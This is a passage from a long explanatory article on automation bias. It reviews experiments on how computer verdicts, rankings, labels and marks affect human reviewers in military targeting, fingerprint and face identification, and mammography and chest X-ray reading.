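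A tool as good as the original reviewers is a large improvement in the first case, but it makes the result slightly worse in the second because the reviewers stop looking at whatever it passes. Minab, as officials have described it, is closer to the first case because no civilian-harm official reviewed the site and nobody is known to have compared recent images. With so little checking in place, such a tool could not have made reviewers much less careful.

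Minab also shows how the fourth case could arise. The databases had carried warnings that Iranian entries needed updating, and commanders bypassed the warnings. A specific flag, such as "playground visible since 2017", would be much harder to dismiss than a general notice, but it would still have to reach someone with the time to read it and the authority to remove the target from the list.

The tool's sources determine whether the second label merely repeats the first. If the tool reads only the main database, it can flag an entry that is old or contradicts itself, but it can't detect a school that the database doesn't mention. Its approval would then repeat the old label and make it more reassuring. If the tool also had recent satellite images, business listings or access to the system that held the analyst's note, it could add evidence that the original entry lacked. The value of an independent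 second judgment by a person likewise depends on what information that person has.

Some fixes need no AI. A link between the two systems would have carried the 2019 note to the people preparing the target. An expiry date could have had the same effect indirectly. An entry that nobody had confirmed within, say, two years would lose its approval until an analyst checked a recent image, so a forgotten entry would drop off the list by default instead of staying on, as it did at Minab. The rule would slow strikes on the first day of a war unless the military kept its lists current in peacetime, and commanders in a hurry could waive it as they waived the warnings.

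Palantir has published no figures for how many bad entries its new function finds or how many good ones it wrongly flags. The military could measure both by planting entries for sites it knows have become civilian. It could also use the exercise to learn whether planners still examine targets the tool has passed.

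## Experiments with a computer's verdict on fingerprints, faces and simulated targets

Experimenters can show people the same evidence with different computer verdicts, or with none, and measure what the verdict changes, whereas nobody can rerun the 2003 Patriot incident without the missile symbol. Researchers have run such experiments with fingerprint examiners during their casework, with students and paid volunteers who compared faces, and with thousands of members of the public who had to tell friendly from enemy targets in simulations.

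### The top of the fingerprint list

When police have a print from an unknown person, an examiner can submit it to an automated fingerprint identification system. The system searches a database and lists similar prints, starting with the most similar, and the examiner decides whether any of them came from the same finger. Because most true matches in ordinary searches appear at the top of the list, first place acts as an implicit verdict.

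Dror and colleagues (2012) gave 23 working examiners 3,680 computer-generated lists of 15 fingerprints as part of their normal casework, after moving the true match up or down in the lists that contained one. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, report that the examiners spent more time on the top print and more often called it a match, whether or not it was. Some of the false identifications came from lists in which the true match was further down. The true match's position also affected how often examiners missed it, either by ruling it out or by calling the comparison inconclusive.

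Examiners spent less time on a true match when it was low on the list, which suggests that they missed some matches because they looked at them less. Lack of attention doesn't explain the false identifications, which were most likely on the prints that received the most time. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes one possible explanation. A crime-scene mark is often poor while the database print is clear, and examiners tend to work backwards from the clear print, trying to confirm features that may not exist in the mark. Extra time spent this way can make a false match more convincing. An examiner who has accepted a false match also has little reason to continue down the list.

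In a separate study, *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021) recorded where 121 examiners looked during 1,444 difficult comparisons. When examiners missed an identification that most others made, they tended to spend less time on the comparison and look at fewer regions of the prints. This is only a correlation, and an examiner may stop early because the prints already look different.

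Examiners who favour the top-ranked print are using real information, which they would be unwise to ignore when time is limited. The experiment removed the usual link between a print's rank and its chance of being the match, so it shows that examiners rely on rank but not that they would do better without it in ordinary searches. The risk of a false identification is greatest when the person sought isn't in the database, because the computer still ranks someone else's print first.

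Case information that doesn't come from a computer can also influence examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite an earlier study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their previous judgments after being told that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

### "Same" and "different" beside a pair of faces

At electronic passport gates in Britain and the European Union, software compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph, and an officer who may be watching up to seven gates is supposed to catch its mistakes. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, simulated this job with students at the University of Kent. Each student judged 210 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 showed two different people. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved"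 for the other 20%.

In the first experiment, 30 students were told to ignore the labels, but they still recognised 81% of the true matches labelled "same" and only 72% of those labelled "different". In the second, another 30 students were told that most labels were right but some were wrong, and to check each pair carefully. The labels had a larger effect on this group, which detected 70% of the mismatched pairs labelled "different" and 69% of those labelled "unresolved", but only 48% of those labelled "same".

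A label could have this effect by drawing attention away from the faces, which would make people worse at telling them apart. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested that explanation with signal detection theory. The researchers recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343. Each volunteer rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and believed the labels came from a computer or from another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels were right half the time.

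The table compares the two studies on the same measures. The threshold for answering "same" is c, so a lower c means that people accept a weaker resemblance as a match and are less likely to reject a false one. Howard and colleagues published their values, while those for Fysh and Bindemann are calculated from their average accuracies.

| Study and label | True matches called "same" | Mismatches called "same" | d′ | c |
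|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann 1 (ignore labels), "same" | 81% | 39% | 1.16 | −0.30 |
| "unresolved" | 76% | 37% | 1.04 | −0.19 |
| "different" | 72% | 31% | 1.08 | −0.04 |
| Fysh and Bindemann 2 (check labels), "same" | 85% | 52% | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| "unresolved" | 74% | 31% | 1.14 | −0.07 |
| "different" | 66% | 30% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Howard and colleagues, "same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
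| no label | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The threshold moves with the label in all three experiments, while sensitivity changes little and in no consistent direction. Students in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment also recognised many more true matches when the label was "same", so the fall from 70% to 48% does not by itself show a loss of skill. In Howard's study, sensitivity was slightly lower with the label "same" than with no label, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

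Howard and colleagues found that labels moved volunteers' answers by nearly the same amount whether the labels supposedly came from a person or a computer. Yet 18% of the volunteers asked about other people's ability to identify a person distrusted it, compared with 8% of those asked about a computer's. The similar effect of the two sources fits what happened on the Vincennes, where a petty officer's announcement was as persuasive as a machine's.

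In the three-step formula, a changed threshold belongs to the reporting step. But signal detection theory cannot distinguish between a volunteer who requires less resemblance when a pair is labelled "same" and one who sees slightly more resemblance in every such pair, because raising every impression by a fixed amount changes the answers in the same way as lowering the threshold by that amount. Howard's results count against distraction, but they do not show whether the label changed how the faces looked.

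#### How much weight the labels received

The size of the shift shows how far people relied on the labels. If a label is right with probability r, a reviewer who combines it perfectly with the visual evidence should have a higher threshold for pairs labelled "different" than for pairs labelled "same", by

ideal shift in c = (2/d′) × ln(r / (1 − r))

Howard's volunteers shifted by 0.22, which would be ideal if the labels were right about 54% of the time. The labels were right 50% of the time, so the volunteers relied on them slightly too much. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, the labels that gave a verdict were right 75% of the time. The ideal shift was therefore about 2.3, but the students shifted by 0.60, so they gave the labels only about a quarter of the weight they should have, even though the wrong ones misled them. The typical student did not blindly trust the computer, though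 the group averages may hide a few people who followed every label.

Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment made students trust the labels more. Another 30 students received feedback on their answers in the first of three blocks and saw no wrong labels until the last. In that final block, their accuracy was lower with wrong labels than with correct ones, by 25 percentage points for matches and 39 points for mismatches. The mismatch figure is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch in that block. When the label was "unresolved", students in this experiment detected as few as 40% of mismatches. They may have learned from the feedback both that the labels were reliable and that nearly all pairs matched.

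According to the formula, a label should also matter more when the evidence is poor, because the ideal shift grows as d′ falls. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that labels did matter more when masks covered part of the faces. This need not be a bias, since a reviewer who can see less has good reason to rely more on an accurate algorithm.

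Time pressure has a similar effect. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After giving a first answer, participants saw a simulated system's verdict and could change their answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Seeing the verdict improved accuracy in every condition, most of all when the faces had been visible for only two seconds. An earlier version with an easier test showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

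Hua's participants still averaged below the system's 92.3% accuracy, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict. They also became less accurate on the pairs that the system got wrong. The faces had disappeared before the verdict appeared, so the verdict could not have made anyone look less carefully. It must have changed how people interpreted their memory of the faces, or what they were willing to report.

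*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) found that face recognition systems help people detect rare mismatches, the kind that matter most at a border, though the systems can also bias their users.

### False matches without a label

Fysh and Bindemann, like Howard and colleagues, chose which pairs received a wrong label. A real algorithm's false matches are between faces it scores as similar, and those faces often look similar to humans too. Reviewers may therefore miss some of these errors even without seeing the label.

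In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this without telling reviewers what the software had decided. They used four commercial algorithms to find pairs of different people that the software would accept as the same person at various security settings. Then 801 untrained reviewers each judged nine of these false matches and three true ones.

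Reviewers had no verdict to follow, and at the lowest of the three security levels they missed 8.5% of the false matches. At the highest, where the software accepted only the closest resemblances, they missed 21% of the false matches and a third of the true ones, and their sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24. Sensitivity at the highest level also varied with the software, from 1.06 to 1.44 across four algorithms of comparable accuracy.

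Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings make human oversight less effective. A person wrongly matched under a strict setting does have less chance of a reviewer noticing, but strict settings are still much safer overall because they produce far fewer false matches. Among ten million comparisons of different people, an algorithm that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 produces 10,000 false matches, and one that wrongly accepts one in 100,000 produces 100. If reviewers miss 8.5% of the first group and 21% of the second, about 850 false matches get through at the looser setting and 21 at the stricter one.

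### Face searches and the arrest of Robert Williams

Police also use face recognition to search for an unknown suspect. As with fingerprints, the software returns a list of candidates, often with a score for each. Stewart and Kukucka tested whether the scores affect the person choosing among the candidates. They recruited 149 people online and showed them a photograph of a suspect alongside three candidates, none of whom was the suspect. They randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84.

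People rated the candidate with the highest score as the most similar to the suspect, at 4.21 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. The label therefore changed how alike the faces seemed, which Howard's study could not establish. But the scores made no difference to whom people identified. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, 38 chose the candidate with a score of 98, 35 the one with 90 and 37 the one with 84.

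A second task replaced the scores with a line of biography. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51% chose the candidate who supposedly had a record of similar crimes, 26% the one who was already in prison when the crime took place, and 23% the one who had served in the military. The criminal record, which is framing rather than a machine's verdict, affected identifications, whereas the score did not. The two tasks are hard to compare, however, because the faces were all white in the first and all black in the second. Most participants were white, and people find it harder to compare faces of another race. Participants were also inattentive, since only 14% passed the attention check as Stewart and Kukucka had planned it.

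The right answer in both tasks was "none of them", but 74% of people chose someone in the first task and 57% did in the second. This may be the most troubling result. A police line-up includes people the police know to be innocent, so the police can recognize some wrong choices. In a list from a face search, everyone is a possible suspect, so no choice looks like a mistake.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reports that in the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, the Michigan State Police had such a list with 243 candidates, and the examiner selected the one ranked ninth. Because the examiner passed over eight higher-ranked faces, the length of the list is a more likely source of the error than obedience to the computer's first choice. The same paper describes experiments by Heyer and colleagues with lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces, one of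 them with Australian government employees who worked as face examiners. Longer lists led to more false identifications and fewer correct ones, and the list in the Williams case was more than twice as long as the longest of these.

Critics of face searches often argue that investigators stop looking once they have a match. We can't tell from the list and the rank whether that happened to Williams, because it depends on what else the police checked before the arrest. Some further checks would have added little. For example, if police put the candidate's picture in a photo line-up, a witness may pick it because it resembles the culprit, which is also why the algorithm selected it. An alibi, a phone record or a receipt would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the face.

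### A robot that disagreed at random

The face experiments involved no threat to anyone, but in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to make the decision feel grave. The researchers told participants they were directing a drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had shown an enemy. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, after which they could change it and decide whether to fire a missile.

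In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3%. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer about 98% of the time. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of trials in the laboratory and 65.0% online, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3%. Decisions to fire followed the robot to a similar degree. A physically present robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and participants still reversed their answer in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

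The symbol had disappeared before the robot spoke, so the robot could not have affected whether participants looked at the symbol. The loss came later, when participants had to choose between their own uncertain memory and the robot's advice. Those who changed their answer had been less confident in it (49 out of 100 on average) than those who kept it (66).

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, partly because a robot that disagrees half the time ought to look faulty. Whether participants could have noticed depends on how often a good adviser would disagree. Let p be a person's accuracy and a the adviser's. If their errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, then

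P(they disagree) = p(1 − a) + a(1 − p)

P(the person is right, given disagreement) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + a(1 − p)]

A participant who was right 72% of the time and a useful adviser who was right 80% of the time would disagree in 37% of trials, or between four and five times in 12. The robot disagreed about six times. Nobody could reliably tell the robot from a useful adviser by counting disagreements over so few trials, and participants never learned which answers were right. If they believed that the robot was 80% accurate, they were right to switch, because their own answer would be correct in only 39% of disagreements. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability above their own, at 3.78 out of 5 compared with 2.85.

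The mistake was therefore in what participants assumed about the robot before they had any evidence. The robot had said that it could process images and that it could be wrong, and from that they assumed it was quite competent. A crew with a new system is in a similar position if nobody has told them its error rate.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how such assumptions vary with people's knowledge of AI. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by wing and tail shape, practised five times with feedback, and then identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received an opinion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which was randomly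 right or wrong, and could change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they understand. People also gave the advice more weight when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

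The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears. Switching includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so a high switching rate is not necessarily a fault. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

A more basic problem is that many participants could barely do the task. In practice, with no time limit and a clear view of the aircraft, they identified an average of 2.65 out of five correctly, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Participants who were close to guessing had almost nothing to lose by following an adviser of unknown quality. It was therefore sensible that people who got no practice aircraft right switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right. The experiment can show when uncertain people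 take advice, but it is less informative about a reviewer who has seen clear evidence against the label.

### Volunteers and trained reviewers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

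In rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. The advice was correct in about half of these rounds, so the rates are more informative when limited to rounds in which the AI was wrong. In those, the estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the AI was well tested as when it was still in training, but this made almost no difference to the civilians.

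Cadets were much better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and for sex, age, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it, and the difference remained. Military training may explain the difference, but the groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets answered in 2025 as part of a course.

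Kahn and colleagues counted the two groups as rejecting correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds. The number of rounds in the analysis matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count appears to include people whose first answer was already right and whom the AI confirmed. Those people did not reject advice, so the true rate of under-reliance must be lower.

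Expertise gives less protection in the forensic studies. Dror's participants were working examiners, and the order of a list still affected them. In the one direct comparison Stewart and Kukucka cite, misleading information at a mock crime scene influenced experienced crime-scene investigators as much as it influenced students. They also note some evidence that professional face examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring a match. Training may improve skill at the task, raising d′, without stopping the threshold from moving with the label.

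Untrained volunteers may be the right sample for studying police face searches. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Across seven agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches. An experiment with highly trained examiners would overestimate how well such users catch errors. Radiologists, by contrast, train for years before their first unsupervised reading.

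What people say about machine advice is a poor substitute for observing how they act on it. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, participants often questioned the robot adviser's authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following it blindly. But the pilots in the false fire-message trials described more caution than they had shown. People may also be more sceptical of a machine's morals than of its ability to recognise an aircraft.

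No experiment reproduced the danger that a real crew faces. Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to change their minds after judging a target civilian than after judging it an enemy, so even imagined deaths made them somewhat more careful. In an air-defence battery, caution can instead favour firing. Wrong labels were also far more common in these studies than they would be in a good operational system. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct verdicts in a row may search less than a student who sees a wrong one every few minutes.

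Training can also make people more or less inclined to trust a system. West Point teaches cadets about the limits of AI and when confidence in it is justified, whereas Patriot crews learned to trust their system. Kahn and colleagues point out that if soldiers follow standing procedures that require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from an individual's bias. A survey of cadets who answer alone, with no commander or procedure to follow, cannot measure such organisational errors.

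## Reading mammograms and chest X-rays with computer marks

Researchers can measure quite directly how computer marks change a radiologist's search for faint signs of disease, because a biopsy or a later scan usually settles whether the patient had cancer, and an eye tracker records how the radiologist examined the image. Software that marks suspicious spots in effect labels the rest of the image too, because radiologists can take an unmarked area to be healthy, much as people assume a word without a red underline is spelled correctly.

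### Cues on a military display

Marks can do harm even when they are all correct. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people, half of them Army personnel, searched hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. The usual targets were tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow on a simulated helmet display pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, and became a frame around the target once it was in view. In 10% of trials the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which was never marked. The researchers drew the device with more contrast than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

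Cues helped people find the ordinary targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear device. Participants found the device more often when the display placed its symbols over the matching points in the terrain than when it kept them in a fixed position on the screen.

Participants could report only one object per trial, so reporting a cued tank ended the search. Some may never have looked at the device because the arrow led them to the tank first. But experts can also miss things they have looked at. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* describes an experiment in which radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. One of the scans contained a picture of a gorilla, and 83% of the radiologists failed to report it, although eye tracking showed that they had looked at it.

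### Cancers the computer left unmarked

In breast screening, a reader examines mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and decides which women to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas that may be abnormal. A British trial of one program, R2 ImageChecker, found no significant effect on readers' average performance, but its 180 cases included only about 16 cancers the software had missed.

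For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 cases with more of these failures. The software had marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, marked 11 only in the wrong place and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the computer's marks. They recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers showed the same cases without marks to 19 other readers, to find out whether the cancers were simply hard to see.

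Sensitivity, the medical term for the share of cancers recalled, is the hit rate in signal detection theory. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the published averages.

| Cases | Marks shown | Cancers recalled | Healthy women recalled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked in the wrong place | Yes | 53% | 8% | 1.48 | 0.66 |
| | No | 66% | 13% | 1.54 | 0.36 |
| Unmarked | Yes | 21% | 6% | 0.75 | 1.18 |
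| | No | 46% | 12% | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Unmarked, leaving out four probably invisible cancers | Yes | 33% | 6% | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| | No | 54% | 12% | 1.28 | 0.54 |

Readers who saw the marks had a higher threshold for recalling a woman, which accounts for most of the difference. Their d′ for wrongly marked cases was almost the same as the other group's. Their d′ for unmarked cases was lower, but much of that gap disappears if you exclude the four cancers that Alberdi and colleagues judged invisible after six experienced readers re-examined them.

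The invisible cancers also suggest that the marks changed readers' threshold for recall. Calculated from the averages, the recall rate for these four women was about 36% without marks and 6% with them. If nobody could see the cancers, readers must have recalled the women for another reason, perhaps because dense tissue and poor films made them cautious. The absence of a mark seems to have removed that caution.

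The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Readers with marks recalled fewer of even the correctly marked cancers, 81% against 90%, although this difference could be due to chance. Lower skill is an unlikely explanation, since 12 of the 20 readers with marks were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. The gap was also largest among the unmarked cancers, as automation bias would predict.

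Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no mark, or may have found something abnormal and decided it was harmless because the computer had not marked it. Without an eye tracker, they could not tell which. The readers had some reason to be reassured by a missing mark. In each set of cases in the earlier trial, the software had left only one or two cancers unmarked and six to eleven normal cases, although normal cases outnumbered cancers by only two to one. Nobody told the readers that the software would miss far more cancers this time. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before.

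### Wrong categories from a supposed AI

Modern systems can suggest a diagnosis as well as mark a location. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising breast findings. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

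AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the average experience in each group.

| Group | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced radiologists | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

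Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that could lead to unnecessary tests.

The drop from about 80% to 20% includes both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice, and some of the radiologists' wrong ratings would have been wrong anyway. No radiologist rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so a better estimate of the harm would require unaided ratings of the same 12 mammograms.

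The radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. If the rates in the table apply to the 40 later mammograms, the inexperienced group rated about 62% correctly, the moderately experienced group 64% and the very experienced group 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%, so only the very experienced group did better than that, and only slightly. The other two groups lost more correct ratings by rejecting good suggestions than they gained by rejecting bad ones.

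The error rate, 12 in 40, was also far higher than a good clinical system's. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

### Eye movements when the AI is wrong

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of the cases and marked a healthy breast in another 14.

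| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled, when the AI had missed them | 71% | 39% |
| Fixations per second in those cases | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Healthy women correctly not recalled, when the AI had marked something | 21% | 39% |
| Length of a fixation in those cases | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

In cases where readers missed a cancer, they made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one place) when using the AI. Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected lesions to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses", as Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. They found no change in eye movements when the AI was right.

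The change in looking was small, however. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives median reading times of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Over that time, a drop of 0.03 fixations per second amounts to about one fixation. One look at the right place can decide whether a reader finds a cancer, but this change alone seems unlikely to explain a 32-point fall in detection. Because the average covers the whole case, it cannot show whether a reader looked at the lesion and dismissed it. Fixations on the lesion would have to be counted separately.

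Without AI, readers recalled 79% of the healthy women whose mammograms the software had wrongly marked, so these images evidently looked suspicious to people too. With the false marks on the screen, they recalled only 61%. In one normal case, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious unaided, but only two did when the AI showed three marks scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them, since 35 out of 100 can seem to mean "probably harmless".

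Readers therefore recalled fewer women in both kinds of case, which suggests a higher threshold for recall, as in Alberdi's study. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* found a similar pattern. In its reader study, AI support lowered the share of cancers detected by 7% and raised specificity, the share of healthy women not recalled, by 28%. But Taib's readers always saw the cases first without AI and then with it, so a general change between the two sessions could have contributed.

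Searching less of an image does not necessarily make the search worse. Gommers and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked 12 radiologists with and without another AI system. With it, they looked longer at the areas containing lesions, and a combined measure of how well their ratings separated cancers from healthy breasts was 4% higher, according to Hall (2025). The share of cancers detected and the reading time did not change. One radiologist's fixations covered 12.3% of a healthy breast without AI and 9.2% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. The narrower search did no harm in a woman without cancer, but it could have if the AI had missed a lesion in the area the radiologist skipped.

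### How often the AI has to be right

Like the face-matching experiments, the studies by Alberdi, Dratsch and Taib contained far more wrong outputs than readers would meet in ordinary use, which makes the computer look worse. Suppose that the AI misses a share m of cancers, that readers detect those cancers less often by L percentage points when they use it, and that they detect the cancers it marks more often by G points. Using the AI then raises the total number of cancers detected if

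G × (1 − m) > L × m

The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in Taib's set, so m was 35%. With a loss of 32 points on those, readers would have to gain more than 17 points on the marked cancers to improve overall. If the AI missed only 10% of cancers, a gain of 3.6 points would be enough. This assumes that the loss, L, stays the same, but it may grow when readers rarely see the AI fail.

Evidence from practice can favour the AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, describes a prospective study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. The general radiologists detected significantly more cancers with AI, at a rate similar to the specialists'. This gain is compatible with Taib's results, because readers can find more cancers overall and still miss some that they would have found alone, and a total detection rate does not show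 those misses.

### Heat maps and other explanations

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. In principle, this gives the reader a reason to reject the AI's suggestion of cancer when the map highlights healthy tissue, and to examine a suspicious area that the map leaves out.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test of this idea led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first unaided, then with AI recommendations, then with both recommendations and heat maps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed the altered ones in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heat maps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. The rates were similar when they judged the case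 before seeing the recommendation. Heat maps helped the least experienced readers most, reducing the rate at which they followed altered recommendations from 41.7% to 20%.

The radiologists always saw the heat maps last, on their third reading of the same mammograms, when they had already used the AI once. The sessions were at least a month apart, but some of the improvement could still be due to practice.

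The researchers created errors by altering the AI model's recommendations, which may also have made the heat maps look more helpful than they are. The maps showed what had influenced the model. If they still reflected its original output, an altered recommendation could conflict with its map, and an attentive radiologist could notice. In a genuine error, the recommendation and the map come from the same faulty computation and may agree. If a harmless shadow misled the model, a map highlighting that shadow could then make the mistake more convincing, because the reader would see a real shadow there.

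There is less direct evidence for that danger than for the benefit. Pesapane warned that "a confident algorithm can also make an error more persuasive", but was commenting on confident AI in general and did not measure the effect of heat maps. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that Dratsch's radiologists followed many wrong suggestions even though their interface included a heat map, but Dratsch did not compare readers with and without it.

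Explanations can also fail to help. In a study led by Jabbour, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. It was 63.9% when they also saw explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Together with Pesapane's results, this suggests that an explanation is useful if it contains recognisable evidence of the model's error. Showing the image regions the model used does not guarantee such evidence.

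Another approach is to tell radiologists how reliable each AI reading is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes such a system for mammograms. The system, presented in December, had 93% sensitivity for cancer, but that figure doesn't measure whether its reliability warnings reduce automation bias. To show that they do, researchers would have to compare how many wrong AI readings radiologists reject with and without the warnings.

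### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

The largest of these experiments found that radiologists generally gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI gave the probability that the patient had each of several conditions. It made some errors, none of which the researchers had planted.

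The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet showing radiologists the predictions did not improve diagnostic quality on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. Seeing the predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and worsened the diagnoses of those who were confident. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved diagnoses on average.

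Agarwal and colleagues explain these results by two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the two as independent, although both depended partly on the same X-ray. In a simplified version of the model,

odds with AI = own odds × (AI factor)ʷ

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds of disease before seeing the AI's output, and the "AI factor" is the likelihood ratio of that output, as in the Kabul calculation. The weight w is 1 if the radiologist uses the factor fully, less than 1 for automation neglect and more than 1 for automation bias. But using the full factor is correct only if the AI's evidence is independent of what the radiologist has already seen. If both are reacting to the same shadow, the AI's output adds less information and the correct factor is closer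 to 1.

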